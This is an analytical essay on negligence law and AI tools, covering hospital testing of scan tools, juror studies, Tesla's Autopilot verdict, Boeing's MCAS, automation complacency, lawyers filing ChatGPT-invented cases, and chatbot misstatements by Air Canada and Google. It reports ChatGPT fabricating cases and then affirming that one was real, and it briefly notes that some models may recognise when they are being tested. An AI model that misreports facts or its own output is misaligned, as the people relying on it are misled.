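Better explanations would help doctors catch some errors. Selbst describes a model that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia. Its developers had designed it so that people could inspect the relationships it used, and they found that it rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, probably because people with asthma seek help early and hospitals treat them urgently. A doctor could see that sending such patients home would be dangerous. But if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, the doctor would not have known whether to believe the link.

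Selbst's argument applies to only some of the tools that hospitals use. When the head-scan tool flags a bleed, a radiologist can usually tell from the same image whether the blood is there. The argument applies much better to a tool that predicts future cancer from a scan that looks normal to every radiologist, because radiologists can't check that prediction by looking at the scan.

Doctors may not question a tool even when they could. In the first experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, published in July 2026, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the doctors gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them. Their general attitudes to AI and their views of the system's reliability made no difference. A hospital therefore cannot assume that cautious doctors will correct a faulty tool.

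The best reply to Selbst is that a patient can sue over the decision to use the tool. Selbst accepts that this decision can be unreasonable, but argues that it has already been made by the time a doctor acts on the tool's output. That is a good defence for the doctor, but not for a hospital that chose the tool without finding out how often it was wrong. Schweikart wonders how anyone could prove a breach of duty if the AI's reasoning is unknown. Like the cyclist, the patient could do this by pointing to a missing precaution, in this case a test of the tool.

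### Testing the tool on local patients

Employers in *Baker* were supposed to measure the noise in their own factories, and a hospital is in a similar position with its own scans. It can run the tool on old scans for which it already knows the diagnosis. Say it collects 300 scans that show a bleed and the tool flags every one. If the tool's true miss rate were p, the chance of no misses in 300 independent cases would be

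(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If the system missed 1% of bleeds, it would have about a 4.9% chance of catching all 300. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is not much above 1%, which matches the rule of thumb (3/300). It cannot conclude that the rate is zero, and if it sees 600 bleeds a year, the result is consistent with up to about six misses a year. A single miss among the 300 would have raised the upper bound to about 1.6%.

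Only scans with a bleed count towards the 300. If one emergency head scan in twenty shows a bleed, the hospital needs about 6,000 scans to find 300 that do. It must also count the false alarms on scans without a bleed, because a tool that flagged every scan would never miss a bleed.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and representative. Ten images from the same patient are not ten independent cases. If only 30 of the 300 positive scans came from the hospital's older scanner, the upper bound for that scanner is about 10%, even though the tool made no mistakes on those scans. If the hospital relies on its radiologists' original reports to decide which scans show a bleed, it will leave out the bleeds they overlooked, so it needs to check what happened to patients afterwards. A tool that only reads scans is unlikely to recognise that it is being tested, although some general-purpose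 models may.

Whether negligence law requires such a test depends, as with the rain trial, on costs and benefits. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tool has a fault specific to this hospital, such as trouble with the older scanner, and that the fault would cause $2 million of harm. A $40,000 test would catch 80% of such faults. If the hospital can then prevent the harm, the test avoids an expected loss of

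0.10 × 0.80 × $2,000,000 = $160,000,

which is four times its cost. The $2 million is not an extravagant figure. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports that payments in radiology malpractice cases averaged $344,197 between 2010 and 2025, so it represents about six such payments.

The conclusion holds even if the invented numbers are some way off. The test would still be worth its cost if the chance of a local fault were as low as 2.5%. Dealing with a fault might mean replacing the scanner or paying for more radiologists, but the test is worthwhile as long as that would cost less than $1.5 million. A small hospital that sees few bleeds might need years to collect enough scans. It could share the testing with hospitals that use the same equipment, or use the tool only as an extra check after a radiologist has read the scan.

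The hospital also has to keep checking the tool after installing it. Suppose it sees 25 bleeds a month, the tool normally misses 1% of them, and the hospital investigates whenever the tool misses two or more in a month. It would have a false alarm about once every three years. If a software update raised the miss rate to 10%, the hospital would have a 73% chance of noticing in the first month. This works only if someone finds the misses. If radiologists stop looking carefully at scans the tool has passed, they will record fewer misses and the tool will appear to have improved.

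### Whether negligence law can keep up

Courts usually learn what counts as careful use of a new technology by seeing how it goes wrong. Selbst gives three reasons why this may not happen with AI:

- Companies keep their systems and failures secret.
- Each system depends on local data, so errors at one hospital may reveal little about errors at another.
- The technology may change before courts have worked out how people should use it.

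Secrecy is a serious obstacle if a patient has to show what went wrong inside the tool. Selbst notes that judges in criminal cases have sometimes refused to let defendants see the software used against them because it was a trade secret. But a patient suing a hospital for negligence mainly needs the hospital's records of how it chose, tested and monitored the tool, and a lack of such records is also useful evidence.

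Local variation makes it harder for a court to say which errors AI tools typically make, but it strengthens the case for a duty to test because a hospital cannot reasonably rely on results from elsewhere. A duty to test also makes the speed of change matter less. A judge in 2030 could decide whether a hospital in 2026 tested the version it was using without knowing anything about the tools on sale in 2030.

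The history of X-rays supports both sides of this argument. The law adapted once operators could measure the dose, but fifteen years passed between *Sweeney* and *Lewis*, and American courts were still divided in 1928. X-rays also follow the same physics in every hospital. Selbst allows that people may learn to work with AI in a similar way, and cites a study of a sepsis tool at Duke University's hospitals in which staff developed expertise about the tool over time.

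Selbst's argument is strongest for AI that recommends a treatment for a particular patient. If the patient gets worse, nobody can know whether the standard treatment would have been better. Researchers could still randomly assign patients to treatment guided by the tool or to usual care, as in the streptomycin trial, and compare the results. But a single hospital can rarely run such a trial, so it would have to rely on trials elsewhere and check whether its patients are similar to the ones in those trials.

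Testing also does not help patients harmed by the errors that remain. Suppose a hospital's radiologists used to miss 20 bleeds a year, and patients could prove carelessness in 8 of those cases. With a well-tested tool, the hospital misses 10, and only 1 patient can prove carelessness. Fewer patients are harmed, but 9 of the 10 have no claim, compared with 12 of the 20 before. Selbst is right that negligence law would then compensate a smaller share of injured people. That is a good argument for another form of compensation, but it does not show that the hospital should have known more about the tool.

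### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

American juries often decide malpractice cases, so a radiologist also has to consider how ordinary people will react. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors and read about two radiologists, one who had missed a brain bleed and one who had missed a chest abnormality. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rates.

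In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was used. This fell to 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Participants were also more sympathetic to the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When both had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were mistaken reduced support for the patient from a half to a third. A hospital that has measured its tool's error rates can therefore help its radiologists in their work and give them evidence to use in court.

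In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Michael Bernstein, who led that study, and colleagues tested whether people judge a radiologist differently if the radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who rejected a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered permanent brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did.

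The second radiologist made the same mistake and caused the same injury, so the participants were probably responding to signs of independent thought. Reading the scan first without the AI takes more time, but it also lets the radiologist form an opinion before the tool can influence it and gives the hospital a record of where the two disagree. AJMC (2026) cautions that the experiment cannot predict real verdicts, and that nobody yet knows whether a double reading helps when the AI has also missed the abnormality.

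Agreeing with AI may not always be the safer choice for doctors. Tacconelli and colleagues asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors about an ovarian cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. Each participant read one of four versions of the case, in which an AI system recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

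When the AI recommended the standard dose, the Americans rated doctors who accepted it 5.45 on average for reasonableness and doctors who rejected it 4.74. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, accepting it scored 5.16 and rejecting it 5.03, which the researchers treated as equivalent. Both German groups showed the same general pattern. The German doctors' results are interesting because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Tacconelli and colleagues infer that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. However, the differences were modest, and every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to find all four decisions reasonable.

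These experiments used short written cases, without the competing experts and jury discussion of a real trial. They are a poorer guide to England, where judges decide negligence claims against hospitals without a jury. They also covered the doctor's decision but not how the hospital had chosen the tool.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* suggests that jurors may not always blame the organisation that deployed a system. Its 199 American participants judged accidents involving generative AI, none of them in a hospital, and divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. About 36% gave some of it to the AI. When the researchers explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, participants moved that blame to the user or the victim in between 27% and 73% of these cases, depending on how the researchers measured it. If real jurors behave similarly, a radiologist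 could end up paying for a hospital's failure to test its tool.

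## Autopilots and driver assistance

Pilots were supervising automatic machines long before radiologists were. On the morning of 18 July 1947, a US Army fighter was flying on autopilot over Wauseon, Ohio, when it hit a small private plane. The small plane fell, killing its owner, Walter Hyde, 23, and his passenger, Joanne Kyle, 18. The army pilot testified that he had looked in every direction every fifteen seconds and never saw the other plane. He did not know he had hit it until he was back at base.

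In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), the federal judge who heard the families' claims, Freed, found that the pilot had been negligent in keeping a lookout and awarded damages against the government. Freed wrote that those in charge of a plane under "robot control" have an "unavoidable" duty to keep a constant lookout, particularly when crossing a recognised airway. An autopilot of that period could hold a course but could not detect other planes, and the pilot needed to know only that to realise he had to keep watch.

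At 220 miles an hour, the fighter covered nearly a mile in fifteen seconds. Freed did not say how often the pilot should have looked, but concluded that a proper lookout would have prevented the collision. That may be optimistic, because when two planes flying straight are about to collide, each stays at the same point in the other's windscreen and is easy to overlook. Under *Brouse*, someone must keep watch, but Freed had no reason to consider how well a person can keep watching a machine that almost never needs help.

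### The crash on Card Sound Road

That question was central to a lawsuit over Tesla's Autopilot, which steers a car within its lane and adjusts its speed. Engineers class Autopilot as a "Level 2" system, meaning the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it as the car approached a T-junction. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car did not sound an alarm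 or brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee knew that the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop for stop signs, and that he was responsible for watching the road. But he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and he expected it to stop for a parked car. He testified at the trial, "I trusted the technology too much" (Axios, *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry*, 2025). A deployer that trains its staff only in their responsibilities may leave them with the same false belief about what the system will do if they neglect those responsibilities.

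Autopilot gives an inattentive driver audible warnings and eventually locks the driver out of Autopilot, which experts in the case called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and switched Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings. Tesla had recorded all this but had not given him extra training or significantly restricted his use of Autopilot. Alan Moore, an expert for the victims, proposed disabling automatic steering for a week after three forced disengagements.

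### What Tesla knew and said

After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board advised six carmakers to confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways of detecting whether drivers were paying attention. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla did not respond. Its owner's manual said that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver, but the car let drivers use it on roads like Card Sound Road. Tesla therefore knew of the limit and left drivers to enforce it.

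Tesla's public statements were much less cautious. In October 2016, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that Teslas on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. Two days before the crash, he predicted that within a year or so human intervention would make driving less safe. There was no evidence that McGee had heard any of this, so it is better evidence of what an ordinary buyer might have expected than of what he believed. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself.

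After the crash, the federal road safety regulator concluded that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive and that its name was misleading, and Tesla issued a recall. Denning warned in *Roe* against judging conduct with hindsight, so these events cannot prove what a careful company would have known in April 2019, but the Safety Board's earlier recommendations can.

### How the jury divided the fault

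Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims for defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation before the trial, according to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025). That left strict liability claims for defective design and inadequate warnings, so the verdict is not a finding of negligence. But one of Florida's tests for a defective design is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is similar to asking whether a precaution was missing.

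Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause of the crash, and it had good evidence. Everyone agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided or lessened the collision. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, the victims' expert on automation, conceded that no study showed that Autopilot users reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers. Bloom still sent the case to a jury, because an injury can have more than one legal cause and there was evidence that Autopilot's design had made McGee complacent. Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn of the obvious danger of driving without looking. Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that reasonable people could disagree about whether that was obvious.

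In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims. The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, and in most states a driver found 67% responsible would recover nothing.

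If McGee had been driving for the haulage firm as an employee and a jury had divided the fault the same way, the firm would probably have been responsible for his share, about $86 million.

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the Eleventh Circuit in July 2026 to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The appeal was still pending at the time, so the verdict is better evidence of how one jury saw the facts than of settled law.

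Tesla's best argument is that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped in time. Its expert tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo. Judge Bloom excluded the daylight tests at 25 miles an hour because they did not show how a car would perform at night at 62, but she allowed the night tests run at about the speed of the crash. This evidence is a strong answer to the claim that the car should have braked, but it does little to answer the claims that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads and monitored drivers with a camera, because those precautions were meant to keep McGee looking ahead. The victims' lawyers also pointed out that Cadillac's rival system already would not work outside the conditions it was designed for.

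### A function the airlines did not know about

McGee knew that Autopilot was switched on, but when Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017, its pilots did not know that its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) existed. Boeing had added this automatic function because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled with its nose pitched up steeply. If a sensor indicated that the angle was too steep, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, and it could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. MCAS was hidden from the airlines, although Boeing's engineers understood it.

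On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down more than twenty times. Before the crash, an airline could not have learned about MCAS from the manual, and a normal flight would not have triggered it. An airline could therefore reasonably rely on the maker, like the employer in *Davie*, which had no way of finding the flaw in its tool.

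Lion Air did have some notice about that particular plane. On the previous flight, another crew had faced the same fault and regained control by switching off the motor that moved the tail surface. Their written report mentioned faulty speed and altitude readings but left out the most alarming symptoms and how they had stopped them. From a full report, Lion Air would have learned that the plane's nose kept pitching down, which was reason enough not to fly it, even though the airline still would not have learned that MCAS existed.

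On 6 November, Boeing warned airlines in a bulletin that a faulty sensor could repeatedly force the plane's nose down, and told pilots to respond by switching off the stabilizer trim motor. Four days later, it named MCAS in a message to airlines. From then on, an airline could not claim that it didn't know about the problem, and it had to make sure that every MAX pilot knew the symptoms and the response.

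It is harder to say whether careful airlines should have stopped flying the plane. The FAA let them fly it. In December 2018, the FAA estimated internally that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly. The airlines did not have that estimate. An airline can argue that it was entitled to rely on its regulator, much as the employers in *Baker* could rely on an official noise limit.

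On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing all 157 people aboard. According to the investigators' preliminary report, the crew switched off the motor, as the bulletin advised, but then could not move the tail surface by hand. They seem to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing later accepted responsibility for compensating the families and agreed not to blame the airline or the pilots, so the families' lawsuits did not decide what a careful airline should have done between the crashes.

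Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter a mistaken MCAS activation, but it had not told them that it was relying on them as a safeguard. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in simulators without the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off.

### Why people supervise reliable machines badly

Psychologists call poor monitoring of a usually reliable machine "automation complacency". Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published a well-known experiment on it in 1993. Volunteers who were not pilots did a simplified flying task on a computer. They steered and managed fuel while an automatic system dealt with faults shown on a set of gauges, and they had to catch any faults the system missed. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability caught about 33% of the missed faults, while those whose system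 kept switching between high and low reliability caught about 82%. In a second experiment, volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the faults.

The volunteers were clearly able to read the gauges, so the problem was how they divided their attention. It makes sense to look most often at whatever seems to need attention, and a consistent machine rarely seems to need it. A lorry driver leaving the yard also has mirrors to check, a delivery to think about and perhaps a radio on.

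A 2018 study by Trent Victor and colleagues suggests that keeping drivers' eyes on the road is not enough to prevent crashes. On a test track, 76 people supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for about half an hour. The car then headed for an obstacle that it would not avoid, either a stationary car or a large bag. Twenty-one people (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle, despite explicit instructions about the system's limits and reminders that had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. People on a test track may assume that nobody will let them come to harm, so the figure might be lower on a public road. Still, the result weakens the argument that a camera would have saved Benavides Leon. A camera might have made McGee look up, but he might still have waited for the car to brake.

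### Counting on human review

Suppose the haulage firm knows that its gate light is wrong about once a month. It tells drivers to look before they pull out, and it assumes they will catch 95% of the wrong signals. A lorry would then pull out in front of someone once every 20 months. If drivers catch only a third, as the volunteers with the consistent machine did, it would happen about every six weeks. The firm would have underestimated the danger more than tenfold, despite knowing how often the light failed.

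Improving the system may also make its reviewers worse at catching errors. Suppose an update makes the light wrong once every ten months instead of once a month, but drivers come to trust it so much that they catch half the errors instead of 95%. A lorry still pulls out in front of someone every 20 months, so the update has made nobody safer. The decline in reviewing won't always exactly cancel the improvement, but a firm won't know whether its reviewers have got worse unless it checks.

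A deployer that relies on human review as a precaution therefore needs to know roughly how well the review works, because the *Carroll Towing* formula values a precaution by the harm it prevents. Similarly, the owner in *The Lady Gwendolen* needed to know how the ship's master used radar.

Under *Baker*, the firm probably does not have to read psychology journals. But regulators have published warnings about complacency for years, and the EU's AI Act mentions over-reliance in its rule on human oversight.

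The firm can also test its reviewers, much as airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. With the road closed, it could turn the light green while a colleague stands in the way, and count how many drivers stop. If 20 of 30 stop, the true rate is probably between about 50% and 80%, which is imprecise but enough to rule out 95%. The drivers must not know which signals are tests. If they know only that tests happen, they may pay more attention, which would also be a benefit.

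Some deployers already have relevant evidence. If the gate system records how long each lorry waits after the light turns green, and one driver never waits, the firm has notice about that driver, just as Tesla's records showed how McGee used Autopilot. Even if nobody at the firm reads the records, a court might well treat the firm as knowing what they contain.

Reviewers also need information to check the system's output against. A driver supervising an autopilot can see the road, but an employee who approves an AI system's rejections of job applicants may see only a score and have thirty seconds to review each one. Testing that employee would probably show that the firm should give reviewers more information and time, or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

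### Whether to blame the supervisor

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers who regard people as unreliable automate what they can and leave people the rest. The operator has to monitor the machine, which people do badly, and take over in the rare cases the machine cannot handle, with skills that have faded from lack of practice. On this view, a human supervisor cannot make up for poor design, and blaming the supervisor lets the designer avoid fixing it. The MAX supports this view, since a better bulletin alone would not have been enough. Before the plane returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compared two sensors and would not keep reactivating, and pilots received simulator training.

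Tesla (2025) argued the opposite in its motion to overturn the verdict. It said that any safety feature may encourage a few reckless drivers while protecting many careful ones, and that a carmaker that has to pay for the crashes the reckless ones cause may drop the feature. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that extra safeguards can themselves be dangerous. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it.

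The Chamber is right about that trade-off, but the trade-off has little bearing on road restrictions or driver monitoring. Tesla compares Autopilot with no Autopilot, whereas a court applying negligence law would compare Autopilot as sold with Autopilot plus one more precaution. A feature may save many lives overall and still lack a cheap safeguard that would have saved another life.

A better reason to keep a duty on users is that they are often the only people who can see the danger in time, as the army pilot was over Ohio, and looking up takes almost no effort. If the law excused everyone who trusted a machine, users would have less reason to look. Juries do not seem eager to excuse them. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. Even in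 McGee's case, the jury gave him twice as much of the blame as Tesla.

Courts can require the user to pay attention and still hold others liable for relying on attention that people seldom sustain. The user's share of the blame should depend on how realistic the task was. McGee had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which at his speed gave him about eleven seconds before he reached it. The Ethiopian pilots had several alarms sounding at once and instructions that did not work as expected. Blaming the driver would do little to help the haulage firm defend itself against the cyclist's claim, since the firm is also liable for the driver's negligence.

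## Invented citations and wrong chatbot answers

A lawyer who gets a list of cases from a chatbot can check in a few minutes whether each one exists, and usually has days to do it, while a driver has only a second or two to notice that a green light is wrong. Lawyers in several countries have still cited invented cases in court filings. Judges have had to decide when this failure became so widely known that a professional could no longer claim to be surprised by it.

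### Six cases that did not exist

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on injuries during international flights. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz needed cases to show that the suit was on time. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used and assumed was "like a super search engine". He asked it for cases supporting his argument, then for more. In March 2023 his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the resulting document without reading any of the cases.

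In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel recounted that six of the cited cases were invented. He called the legal analysis in one, *Varghese*, "gibberish". Schwartz, the lawyer who had used ChatGPT for the research, looked for the full text of *Varghese* and could not find it, but he testified that he "just never thought it could be made up".

Schwartz took less care than Dr Graham, who inspected every ampoule but did not know that ampoules could have invisible cracks. Schwartz cited opinions he had seen only in excerpts. ChatGPT had been public for only three months, but lawyers have always had reasons to read the cases they cite, since a later court may have overruled a case or a quotation may be misleading out of context. Trying to read the full opinions would have exposed the invented ones even if nobody had known that chatbots invent cases.

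Schwartz and LoDuca also had plenty of notice. Avianca's lawyers wrote in March that they could not find most of the cases, and in April Judge Castel of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered LoDuca to produce copies. The lawyers filed more text from ChatGPT, and LoDuca falsely claimed to be on holiday to get extra time. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered yes. Castel saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, and he wrote that matters would look quite different if the lawyers had promptly admitted what had happened. He sanctioned them for bad faith, fined them and their firm $5,000, and made them write to Mata and to each judge to whom ChatGPT had falsely attributed an opinion.

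### Once everybody knows

Two years later, English judges had little sympathy for lawyers who said they were surprised. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court dealt with two cases together. In one, the barrister Sarah Forey had cited five non-existent cases while seeking temporary housing for her client. In the other, a solicitor had filed research that his client had done with AI tools, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist.

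The High Court of Justice called the risks of using AI for legal research "now well known" and listed warnings that English professional bodies had published since October 2023. A lawyer who uses AI for research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. A lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research must check it too, just as they would check a trainee's work. The court also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to make their lawyers comply, and warned that judges would ask in future whether those steps had been taken.

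Forey denied using AI. According to 11KBW (2025), a set of barristers' chambers, the judges concluded that she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and not told the truth about it. Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* reports that her conduct was serious enough for contempt of court. The judges did not start contempt proceedings, partly because she was junior and there were questions about her supervision.

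The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit has since dealt with the same problem in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026). As an appellate decision, it carries more weight than *Mata*. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) cites both cases as evidence that courts can punish unchecked AI falsehoods under existing duties. But sanctions are not automatic, and Restrepo and colleagues note that a judge declined to impose them in *United States v. Cohen* because nobody had established bad faith.

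None of these rulings awarded damages for negligence. They enforce duties that lawyers owe to the court, and a judge can punish a breach even if it caused no loss. Contempt requires more than carelessness, because the lawyer must know the material is false or lack an honest belief that it is true. The closest English remedy to damages for negligence is a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers pay for expense caused by their improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct. Hausfeld's *Fake it ‘til you… get referred to the SRA* records that the judge who first heard the costs application in *Ayinde* found the lawyers' conduct was all three. English courts take "negligent" here to mean falling below the competence expected of ordinary members of the profession, which is very close to the ordinary standard of care.

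A client who sues over invented citations also has to prove that the citations caused a loss. Mata might have struggled to do so, because Castel dismissed his claim against Avianca as filed too late, and citing real cases would probably not have saved it.

The sanctions rulings are still useful evidence of what reasonable care involves. They establish that a competent lawyer knows about invented citations and can easily check for them. Similarly, under the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, breaking a rule does not automatically make a lawyer liable to a client but can be evidence of a breach. An accountant or engineer who submits a report with invented sources would also have trouble arguing that the problem was unforeseeable. The warnings were addressed to lawyers, but other professionals use the same tools, which fail in the same way. Denning similarly expected hospitals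 to apply a warning about alcohol to phenol.

### How much of the tool a lawyer must understand

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, advises on how the association's model rules apply to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers do not have to become experts in the technology, but they need a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can do and where it goes wrong. This is mostly knowledge of how the tool behaves. They can get it from somebody who knows more, and they have to keep it up to date.

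How much a lawyer has to check depends on the tool and the task. Suggestions for arguments need less checking than a document for a judge, because the lawyer will think each suggestion through before using it. The Opinion also discusses a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer may not need to read all the rest.

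Whether that is careful enough depends on what the summaries are for. If the lawyer checks 100 summaries and finds no mistakes, then by the 3/n rule up to about 3% of the tool's summaries could still be wrong, which is 60 in a set of 2,000. That may be fine for deciding which contracts to read first, but it would be a poor basis for telling a client that none of the 2,000 lets the other side cancel if the client's company is sold.

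Citations in a court document are different because checking every one is practical. If a brief cites 30 cases and two are invented, a lawyer who looks up ten at random has about a 44% chance of missing both. Looking up all 30 at three minutes each takes an hour and a half.

Restrepo and colleagues want lawyers to understand more about the mechanism, stop thinking of AI as a black box and base their checks on how these systems fail. They base this argument on a greatly simplified language model with a single "attention head", the component that weighs earlier words when the model chooses the next one. They represent facts, sound law, difficult legal questions and falsehoods as four sets of coordinates, and calculate which kind of content the model would produce next. Given some facts and a difficult question, the model repeats the facts, produces six pieces of sound law and then switches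 to an invented case. Restrepo and colleagues conclude that invented cases are partly a foreseeable result of the design.

They chose the coordinates for the illustration, and real models have many layers and attention heads, so the calculation cannot predict when ChatGPT will invent a case. But their practical advice is good, and a lawyer can act on it without knowing what an attention head is. A lawyer who finds the first few paragraphs accurate may relax just before the first falsehood, and lawyers most want help with difficult questions that have few real precedents, where the tool may be least reliable.

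### The airline's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. In fact, the airline did not give the discount after the journey, according to a page on the same website that the chatbot linked to in its answer. Air Canada refused him a refund, and he took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small claims.

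In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) argues more generally that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because businesses could otherwise escape liability by replacing employees with software.

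Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation, which covers loss caused by relying on a careless false statement. Judges are reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, and negligent misrepresentation is one of the main exceptions. The tribunal held that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect him to know that one part of its website was more reliable than another. It awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

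Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what sort of chatbot it was, but this made no difference to the result, since the tribunal could compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's own policy. The reasoning on breach is thin. The tribunal did not identify the precaution that Air Canada should have taken, so its approach looks rather like strict liability. It could easily have named one, such as testing the chatbot on common fare questions before customers used it, or having it display the wording of the policy. *Moffatt* does not bind other courts, even in Canada, but an English or American claimant could make the same argument.

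### Google's summaries

A larger dispute over wrong answers reached the Munich Regional Court I (2026), which ruled on 28 May. The case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries Google displays above its search results. When someone searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 together with the German word for "scam", which Google's own autocomplete suggested, the overview began with "Yes" and linked the company to dubious business practices. It mixed up the publisher with unrelated firms, and the first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher or its subsidiary.

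The publishers complained to Google on 2 February. Google sent them to an online form, and a similar summary was still appearing eight days later.

The judges applied sections 1004 and 823(1) of the German Civil Code, under which a company can obtain an order against unlawful statements that damage its reputation. This kind of claim does not depend on fault, as the judges noted in the official German text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), so the case was not about negligence. The publishers received a preliminary injunction, backed by fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, but no damages.

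Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The Munich Regional Court I accepted that the point about users might be true, but held that it did not excuse a false statement. German law already holds publishers liable for a misleading headline even if the article corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The overview could likewise be understood on its own, and nothing in it suggested it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

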